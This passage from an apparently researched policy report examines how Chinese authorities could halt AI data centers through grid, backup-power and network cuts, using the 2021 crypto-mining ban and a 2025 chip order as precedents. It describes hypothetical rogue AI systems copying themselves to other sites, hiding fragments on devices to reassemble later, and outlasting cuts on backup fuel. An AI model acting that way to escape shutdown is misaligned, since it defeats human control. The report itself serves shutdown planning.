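| Fuel use | 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour | 7,500 liters an hour |
| Smaller fuel reserve | 12 hours | 90,000 liters |
| Larger fuel reserve | 48 hours | 360,000 liters |
| One tanker delivery | 30,000 liters | 4 more hours |

The battery figure comes from Kingsoft Cloud's terms, which require two power paths and enough batteries on each to last 15 minutes. If both paths were working, each would carry half the load and the batteries could last half an hour or more. But the servers might overheat before then if the cooling system had no power.

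Disabling one generator would make little difference. The same terms limit generators to 90% of their capacity and require spares. A 30-megawatt site with two-megawatt generators would need 17 of them, plus at least one spare.

With the larger reserve of 360,000 liters, the site could run for two days after a grid cut, and six tankers a day would keep it running indefinitely. Police could stop the tankers at the gate, but an operator determined to protect one job could make the fuel on site last longer by switching off everything else. At a load of 5 megawatts, the reserve would last about 12 days.

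In two days, the servers could do nearly three-quarters of the calculations that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in a whole training run. About 22 megawatts would reach them after cooling and other overheads. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's chips in Horinger, that would power chips with a combined peak speed of about 10.5 EFLOPS. The calculation assumes they run at 40% of that speed for the full 48 hours.

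### Direct lines from wind and solar farms

The grid company's control may weaken as data centers get more power from elsewhere. China's annual government work report first mentioned computing-electricity coordination in 2026, according to *算电协同的战略紧迫性与现实梗阻* by Li and Wang (2026) of the credit-rating agency Dagong. The policy aims to match data centers with renewable power and make them adjust their electricity use to the grid's needs. New data centers in the hubs must get more than 80% of their power from green sources.

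One way to do this is to run a line directly from a wind or solar farm to a data center. Chongqing's plan promotes such lines, along with small local grids and energy storage. It also lets data centers buy green electricity or certificates through the market, so a site can meet the 80% target and still get all its power through the public grid.

Suppose a direct line from a wind farm met half of the 30-megawatt site's power needs on average. After a grid cut, the larger fuel reserve might last four days instead of two, and longer in windy weather. Officials would also have to order the wind farm to disconnect, and a different company in another county might own it.

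A direct line to a wind or solar farm doesn't make a data center independent of the grid. Many wind and solar installations shut down automatically when they lose the grid's signal, so the site would need special equipment to keep them running. It would also need power on calm nights. At the end of 2025, new storage systems in China could run at full output for an average of only 2.58 hours. Li and Wang cite an estimate that without good coordination, a data center relying on direct green power might be able to use less than half of the electricity its wind or solar farm produces.

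Most sites will therefore probably keep their grid connection. But a site designed to run through long grid failures could also run through a deliberate cut, using the same power equipment, batteries and local generation.

### Rationing and protected customers

China already has procedures for cutting off electricity during shortages. Under its rules on "orderly electricity use", local governments draw up lists of users each year and grid companies carry out the restrictions. They first ask users to shift their use to other hours, then impose limits, and disconnect users only as a last resort.

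The rules protect emergency services, important government bodies, telecoms, hospitals, financial institutions and water suppliers, among others, but have no separate category for AI data centers. A carrier could probably claim protection for its campus as a telecom facility, and the operator of a private site that hosts a bank's systems might make a similar case. The case for a city-owned center that only trains models would be weaker, unless local officials had put it on their own list.

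These lists could help officials identify the sites that need special care. But according to Li and Wang, grid dispatchers can't readily see how much of a data center's load is adjustable, which jobs have priority or what backup is available. A dispatcher ordered to cut 20 megawatts of AI computing would therefore have to ask the data center which load to cut.

Rationing also differs from a shutdown in its aim, which is to reduce demand on the grid. A data center that switches to diesel meets that aim even if all its chips keep running. Past success in saving electricity, including the power cuts to cryptocurrency miners, is therefore only partial evidence that officials could stop computing at sites with good backup power.

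Large power cuts also need preparation. Supply and demand on the grid must always balance, and suddenly disconnecting several campuses that each use hundreds of megawatts could disturb the voltage or frequency for other users. Dispatchers would want to reduce generation at the same time, so they might prefer to shut down a large cluster in steps.

### What a site-wide cut would take down

Carriers' campuses often host much more than AI. Suppose officials wanted to stop one training job in an AI cluster that shared a campus with a payment company's servers and the district health and government clouds that China Telecom runs in Shanghai.

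| Service on the campus | If the carriers cut the network | If power and backup both stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI training job | Continues | Stops, but saved copies remain |
| Hospital records | Hospitals lose access unless they have local copies | The same, with possible damage to open files |
| Government services | Residents can't apply or pay online | The same, with a slower recovery |
| Payments | New payments fail or move to another site | Payments in progress may need checking |

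A network cut would therefore harm every user except the one it was meant to stop. Cutting all the power would stop the training job, but it would harm the other services more than a network cut would. Once the power returned, their staff would have to restart servers in the right order, check the databases and replace any parts that had failed.

Important services should have a copy at a second site. Payment companies normally keep one, so their customers might notice only a short interruption. A district health cloud may have a backup of its data but no spare servers ready to take over. An AI customer with its own backup site could restart the dangerous job there.

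South Korea had a failure on this scale in September 2025, when a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon led to 647 government systems going offline, including mobile identity cards and the post office's banking services. The fire directly hit only some of the systems, and staff shut down most of the others as a precaution. Many of the 647 systems took weeks to restore.

Officials could limit the damage by cutting power to a single hall or row. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes unplugging only the AI chips while the rest of the building keeps its power, with cameras or inspectors to confirm it. Someone who knows which racks to disconnect would have to do this from inside the building. The paper also recommends keeping AI chips apart from other important computing, which would make officials much less hesitant to shut down a whole building.

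### Choosing between the two

The table compares cuts of different sizes. The times are rough estimates that assume the companies have already accepted the order.

| Cut | Likely speed | Precision | Computing that continues | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All network links to one site | Minutes to hours | One site | Jobs with local data | Loss of every online service there |
| A region's outside links | Hours to days | One region | Nearly everything inside | Loss of payments, messages and remote work |
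| Encrypted web traffic at the border | Minutes | One type of traffic | Everything inside China | Loss of foreign services |
| Grid supply to one site | Seconds for the switch, days to take effect | One site, if it has its own lines | Everything, until the fuel runs out | Few at first |
| Grid supply and backup at one site | Minutes with help inside | One site | Nothing | Loss of every service there, possible file damage |
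| Grid supply to a region | Minutes to hours | One region | Sites with generators | Loss of power to homes, shops and water pumps |

A regional blackout would be a particularly poor way to shut down data centers. Homes and small businesses would lose power at once, while large data centers, which have some of the best backup power in the region, would be among the last to shut down. A network cut is better for containing an AI system that is spreading, and a full power cut at one site is better for stopping a training run.

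The network and power cuts could also be combined. The carriers could isolate the site while electricians went to shut off the backup generators and open the breakers. This would keep an AI system from copying itself elsewhere during the hours or days that the backup power lasted. A carrier, a grid company and a facility operator would have to act in the right order, although they have different owners and regulators and no common control room.

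### What studies of emergency cuts concluded

Vermeer examined ways for the United States to act alone against a rogue AI system that had spread around the world, and concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective. Stopping internet routing would work only if the government controlled nearly all the largest network companies at the same moment and the AI system could not set up routes of its own.

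China would have less trouble with the first condition inside its own borders, since three state-owned carriers run most of the network. The second would be just as uncertain there. Physical cuts don't fully solve the problem, because large internet companies have private fiber and some users have satellite links. Vermeer also points out that an internet shutdown would only contain the AI system, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

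The same paper rejects detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, except perhaps in the most extreme case. Buildings would shield many of the machines, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack. If officials know which sites to target, the paper considers cutting power to a group of data centers or a region a better option. But its main analysis doesn't cover such local cuts, so it doesn't test how well they would work against sites with days of fuel.

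Barnett and colleagues also distinguish between an AI system in a few known data centers and one that has spread widely. In the first case, authorities could find the sites and shut them off. For the second, Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a subject for research, and say it is unclear whether stopping the system would be technically possible.

Gruetzemacher reserves widespread power cuts for cases where humanity is about to lose all control, because they could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. An emergency that spread beyond one data center would probably involve many, so officials might have little time after closing one site to decide whether to close a region.

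Restoring service could be as risky as cutting it, because a hostile AI system might hide pieces of itself on people's devices and reassemble them once the network came back. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting data centers in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. Chinese authorities restored service in Xinjiang in stages, which shows that they can reopen a network a few services at a time. But they were choosing which websites people could see, and checking thousands of servers for a hidden program would be much harder.

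Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to approve a cut if they know that hospitals, food suppliers and other essential services can get through it. To prepare, the carriers would need to move health and government clouds away from large AI clusters, or give those clouds separate power and network connections. This would cost money and leave some buildings less full, but a carrier could then disconnect an AI cluster without disconnecting a hospital.

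## What happened when Beijing ordered computing switched off or replaced

Two orders from Beijing give some idea of how a shutdown might go. In 2021 the central government banned cryptocurrency mining, and in 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips. Neither was an emergency measure, but both had to reach people who controlled machines in many provinces, and officials then had to find out whether those people had obeyed. The mining ban is much better documented. Most of the mining machines were off within about five weeks, but many were running again by the autumn.

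### From Beijing to the power companies

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that guess answers to a mathematical puzzle. A correct guess lets the miner add a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earn new coins. The combined speed of all the machines is the network's hashrate, measured in EH/s, or billions of billions of guesses per second. Hashrate can't be converted into EFLOPS, because mining chips do only this one calculation.

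The national crackdown began on 21 May 2021, when the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee announced that it would act against Bitcoin mining and trading. The announcement set no deadline for closing the mines and left the details mainly to provincial governments.

Inner Mongolia had already announced in March that it would close all its cryptocurrency mines by the end of April, after missing its energy-saving targets. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reported that the region opened a platform in May where the public could report miners, then proposed tough penalties. The draft rules would also cut the energy allowance of industrial parks, data centers and power plants that gave miners space or electricity, and telecom companies that took part could lose their licenses.

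On Friday 18 June, Sichuan's energy bureau and planning commission ordered state-owned power generators and distributors to cut off 26 cryptocurrency mining sites by Sunday, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. The companies also had to look for other mines on their networks, disconnect any they found and report on progress by 25 June. Earlier that month, the energy bureau had asked the companies how many mines they supplied and how closures would affect the local hydropower business.

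Most of the 26 sites had registered with the government. They were in special zones that Sichuan had set up to use surplus hydropower in the rainy season, and they paid extra for a stable supply from the grid. Their registration made them easy to find, so they lost power first. Many other mines bought electricity directly from small power plants, and The Block expected the order to be less effective against them because the grid company couldn't see those deals.

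The order caused some confusion, even though it was short and specific. Copies circulated online the day it was issued, but the energy bureau told reporters it was still checking whether they were genuine, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). Industry sources said the copies were genuine. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) described the 26 sites as suspected mines that the province would close once it had confirmed what they were doing. The city of Ya'an, which had some of the sites, promised the province it would end all Bitcoin and Ether mining within a year.

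The detailed national rules came last, in a notice that the NDRC and ten other central bodies signed on 3 September and published on 24 September. It banned new virtual currency mines immediately and told local governments to set timetables for closing existing ones. Beijing would coordinate, provinces would take overall responsibility, and cities and counties would carry out the policy. When the central government assessed local governments' energy saving, it would also consider whether they had blocked new mines, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

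By then most of the closures were three months old. The network's hashrate had hit its low on 27 June, 37 days after the first announcement and a week after the Sichuan deadline. Provincial governments and power companies had evidently acted on a political signal without waiting for a full set of rules.

### How much mining stopped

The best-known estimates of where mining takes place come from the University of Cambridge. Hashrate Index, an industry data service, has published more recent ones.

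| Date | China's estimated share of Bitcoin mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | About 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The strongest evidence that machines stopped is the fall in the network's total hashrate, which anyone can estimate from how quickly new blocks appear, without knowing where the machines are. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports a 38% fall in June 2021. If China had 46% of the network and nothing changed elsewhere, about four-fifths of Chinese mining had stopped by the end of the month.

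The zero for July and August is much less believable. Cambridge locates miners by the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, groups that combine their computing and share the rewards. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* says the pools supplying data have covered only 32% to 38% of the network. Miners can also use a virtual private network (VPN) to make their traffic appear to come from another place. Cambridge's map shows large shares for Germany and Ireland, where the researchers know of no significant mining.

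The jump from zero to 22% in one month is also unlikely to reflect miners switching machines back on, since finding or building that many hidden sites would take longer. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many miners had never stopped. They probably disguised their location right after the ban, then went back to Chinese connections as they became more confident. Small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity helped them stay hidden.

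China's share then held steady while the whole network grew, so mining in the country rose from about 30 EH/s in September 2021 to about 40 EH/s in January 2022. Many other miners had shipped their machines abroad, and by late December the network had almost fully recovered.

The ban was a considerable success in its first summer as a way to save electricity in China, but much less successful as a way to stop every machine. Perhaps a fifth kept running, and the officials in charge would have had trouble locating them.

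### A mine disguised as a data center

The most serious known case of an official protecting cryptocurrency miners is that of Xiao Yi, who was Party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province (not the capital of Fujian) and later a vice-chairman of Jiangxi's political advisory body. While he ran Fuzhou, the city supported Genesis Technology, which presented itself as a big-data and cloud-computing business but mined cryptocurrency.

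The company was too large for the city to overlook. A state television documentary in January 2022 reported that it had more than 160,000 machines and used about a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity between 2017 and 2020. According to the documentary, Xiao had departments fabricate statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use.

Party investigators opened a case against Xiao in May 2021, the month the national crackdown began, and the Party expelled him in November. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for taking about 125 million yuan (roughly $17 million) in bribes and for abuse of power. The abuse of power charge covered his support for the mining company, including subsidies and help with its power supply.

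The case shows the risk of relying on official reports in a shutdown. A city that can misreport a tenth of its electricity use for years could also misreport what an AI center is doing, and the national platforms depend partly on data from the centers themselves. But Xiao's sentence gave other officials a strong reason to be careful, even though the bribery alone would have brought a long prison term.

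Other companies used the same disguise as Genesis. Huanqiu reports that some mines posed as cloud-computing or data-center projects to avoid supervision, and the September notice told local governments to check big-data parks for them. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that in November 2021 the NDRC's spokeswoman said the commission would focus on industrial-scale mining and on state-owned organizations that mined. So six months after the first announcement, some of the mining was on the state's own premises.

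In 2022, a year after the main shutdown, Shanghai was still looking for hidden cryptocurrency mines and relied on data-center operators to make the first checks. The city's economy and information technology commission told operators to inspect their sites, stop any mining by themselves or their customers, and sign a pledge by 25 June. Operators that broke the pledge would face higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

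### Mining under a ban

By late 2025, mining in China had revived. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* cites the 14% estimate from Hashrate Index and a higher estimate of 15% to 20% from the data firm CryptoQuant. Canaan, which makes mining machines, also earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022.

Miners told Reuters that they went where electricity was cheap. One had started in Xinjiang in late 2024, using power that the region couldn't send elsewhere. A source at a machine maker also attributed the mining to some indebted local governments having built too many data centers, which left them with computing and electricity to spare. Pressure to use such spare capacity would also make a long halt of AI computing hard to maintain.

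The recent estimates also have weaknesses. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes a method that blends pool data, machine sales and the use of particular control software. Sales show where machines were bought, which may not be where they run. Because Cambridge used a different method, the fall from 21% in 2022 to 14% in 2025 may not be a real decline.

Shares can also hide how much mining there is. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China at about 115 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026. The whole world had about 150 EH/s in early 2021, so even if Chinese miners had half of that, they had less than they do now. Newer machines make more guesses per unit of electricity, so China may well have fewer machines than before the ban.

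Compliance was hard to measure after a new round of inspections in Xinjiang in December 2025. Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) reported initial claims from industry sources that 400,000 machines had gone offline, with a combined 100 EH/s and a power draw of about 1.3 gigawatts. Days later, TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) concluded that the lasting loss was nearer 20 EH/s. American miners had cut their power use during a cold snap at the same time, and early reports had confused the two events.

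Some Xinjiang miners may have switched off their machines for the weekend and restarted them once the inspectors left. TheEnergyMag suggests that officials tolerated remote mines whose owners kept quiet, until some owners boasted on social media. Enforcement has continued, and Philpot thinks it caused part of an 8% fall in China's hashrate over the year to mid-2026.

At the ratio of power to hashrate in Harper's report, 115 EH/s would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, or more if many of the machines are old. That is almost nine times the estimated power of the computing equipment running at Huawei's Horinger campus. This much mining was still running in China five years after the national ban, even though a Party secretary was in prison and officials' performance reviews covered mining.

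### The order to remove foreign AI chips

The second order concerned AI data centers directly, but far less about it is public. In November 2025, two people told Reuters that the government had issued guidance requiring new data-center projects that had received any state money to use only Chinese AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025).

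In the preceding weeks, regulators had told projects less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. They would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources didn't explain whether the 30% referred to money spent, buildings finished or servers installed. A center that bought its chips last could be above the threshold by one of these measures and below it by another.

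The sources didn't name the regulators behind the order and weren't sure whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. The NDRC and CAC didn't answer questions about it. The public record doesn't show what deadline the projects were given, who inspected them or how many chips were removed.

The order could affect many projects because most data centers in China had received some public money. AI data centers had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. Even a private company's project could fall under the order because of a local subsidy. This happened to a technology firm in a northwestern province, which had planned to install Nvidia chips and put its project on hold before breaking ground.

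That suspension shows that Beijing can stop a project through its funding, whoever owns it, but no chips were running there. A center less than 30% complete is unlikely to have many customers, and the centers most likely to be in full use got individual reviews instead of an automatic order. The instruction was designed to change what companies bought, so it probably interrupted very little computing.

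### A year after the chip order

In November 2026, plans for Chinese AI projects still commonly included Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The projects included ventures backed by local governments, universities and regional computing centers, and some were already operating.

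This is weaker evidence of widespread disobedience than it first appears. The total includes planned investments as well as finished sites, and buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Some projects may have had no state money, and others may have been far enough along for regulators to let them continue. A center in Gansu expected thousands of Nvidia chips by the end of the year, but it is unclear whether they arrived.

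Large private companies kept trying to buy Nvidia chips. By October 2026 Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had reportedly ordered more than 3 million of a new Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price (*China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says*, 2026). Nvidia couldn't promise to deliver them. The market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still had 34% of AI chip shipments in China in the first half of 2026. Beijing's reported order covered only state-funded projects, so heavy buying by private companies doesn't show that anyone broke it.

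Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, that buyers were also moving toward Chinese chips. Beijing's order is one possible cause. Another is that the United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022. A center that switched to Huawei might have been obeying Beijing or might have been unable to get anything else, and no public figures show how many switched for each reason.

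Beijing's plans have to allow for a shortage of Chinese chips. In June 2026 officials were drafting a five-year program, worth about $295 billion, for a national network of AI data centers. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, reports that the network would use 80% Chinese technology, which would leave room for some foreign equipment. Even that target could run into the limits of domestic chip production, according to James (2026) in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Beijing has good reason to grant exceptions if it wants computing capacity to grow this fast.

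### Did the carriers obey more readily?

There is little direct evidence either way. No carrier has announced that it removed foreign chips because of the order, and nobody has published a comparison of carriers with local centers. It is also unclear whether the order covered the carriers' own investments, since "state funds" might mean only government grants and subsidies.

The carriers' purchases in 2026 fit the policy, since China Telecom's big server order and China Mobile's platform in Guangdong both favored Huawei's technology. Local projects are more mixed. Shenzhen's large cluster uses only Chinese technology, but some of the Nvidia-based projects that Reuters found had local-government backing.

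A likely explanation is that the carriers buy in a few very large tenders, which headquarters and SASAC can steer. Local centers answer to hundreds of governments and need paying customers, many of whom prefer Nvidia. But the carriers were buying Huawei chips well before the order, and their existing clusters contain chips from different makers. Their record suggests that Beijing can guide a carrier's purchases, but it doesn't show how quickly a carrier would switch off machines that were earning money.

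### How an emergency halt of AI would differ

The table compares the miners of 2021 with today's large AI centers. Several of the differences would make it easier for officials to shut the centers down, but more of them would make it harder.

| | Miners in 2021 | Large AI centers | Effect on an emergency halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Often small, some off the grid | Large campuses, many on monitoring platforms | Easier to find |
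| Machines | Each can work alone | Training needs thousands of linked chips | Harder for a large job to hide |
| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and generators | Harder to stop by cutting the grid supply |
| Neighbors | Mostly separate from essential services | May share a campus with health or government systems | More damage from a broad cut |
| Official attitude | A waste of electricity | A national priority | More hesitation |
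| Moving the work | Miners ship machines | Customers copy files | Harder to keep stopped |
| Warning | Days to months | Possibly minutes | Less time to prepare |

The state's biggest advantages in shutting down AI centers, compared with cryptocurrency mines, are that the centers are large and easy to find. Sichuan could cut off 26 mining sites in a weekend because it had a list of them, and the national platforms and ministry surveys now provide much longer lists of AI centers. Officials could assign someone to call each of the 52 facilities that had more than 10,000 AI chips in mid-2026. They could never have done that with miners in sheds beside small hydropower plants.

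A large training run would also be hard to split across small sites, as miners did with their machines. A mining machine needs only electricity and a slow internet connection, so an owner can put fifty in one village and fifty in the next. A large training run depends on fast links between its chips, so if officials closed the largest sites, the developer couldn't easily carry on in a hundred small ones. A finished model would be easier to spread out, because it can answer users, or copy itself, on far fewer chips.

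During the mining ban, anyone could also see the network slow down as Chinese miners switched off, although they couldn't tell exactly which machines had stopped. AI computing has no comparable public signal, so officials would depend on operators' reports and inspections. The December 2025 confusion in Xinjiang arose even though mining has such a signal, so early claims about an AI halt would deserve considerable suspicion.

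Political support may matter more than any technical difference between mining and AI. Beijing had decided that mining contributed little to the economy, and local officials could close a mine without missing a target. To halt AI, the same officials would have to act against the five-year plan's computing target and against companies in which their own cities had invested. But they did change course on mining once Beijing made its wishes clear, even though some had courted miners with cheap power, and they might do so again in an emergency.

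The two kinds of shutdown also have different standards of success. Stopping four-fifths of mining saved nearly four-fifths of the electricity. If an AI system had copied itself to several sites, stopping four-fifths of the copies would still let it spread again from the rest. A ban on large training runs could work despite more evasion, since small hidden clusters would take a long time to train anything dangerous. China's experience with miners is therefore more encouraging for a treaty limiting training than for containing a runaway system.

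Keeping AI computing switched off would be hard, as it was with cryptocurrency mining. Miners found new premises or waited for the inspectors to leave, and some spent weeks or months moving their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States. An AI customer with a saved copy of its model might need only hours to restart elsewhere, so the authorities would have to block restarts from the first day. In the mining crackdown, the national notice banning new mines came four months after the crackdown began.

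Neither order shows that Beijing can stop computing across the country within hours. The chip order has no published timetable. In the mining ban, Sichuan gave its power companies two days to act. But that order came 28 days after the announcement in Beijing, and in that time the energy bureau had found out which sites to cut off. A one-EFLOPS center that started a training run on the day of such an announcement would be about a day away from reaching the draft treaty's limit when the power companies received their order.
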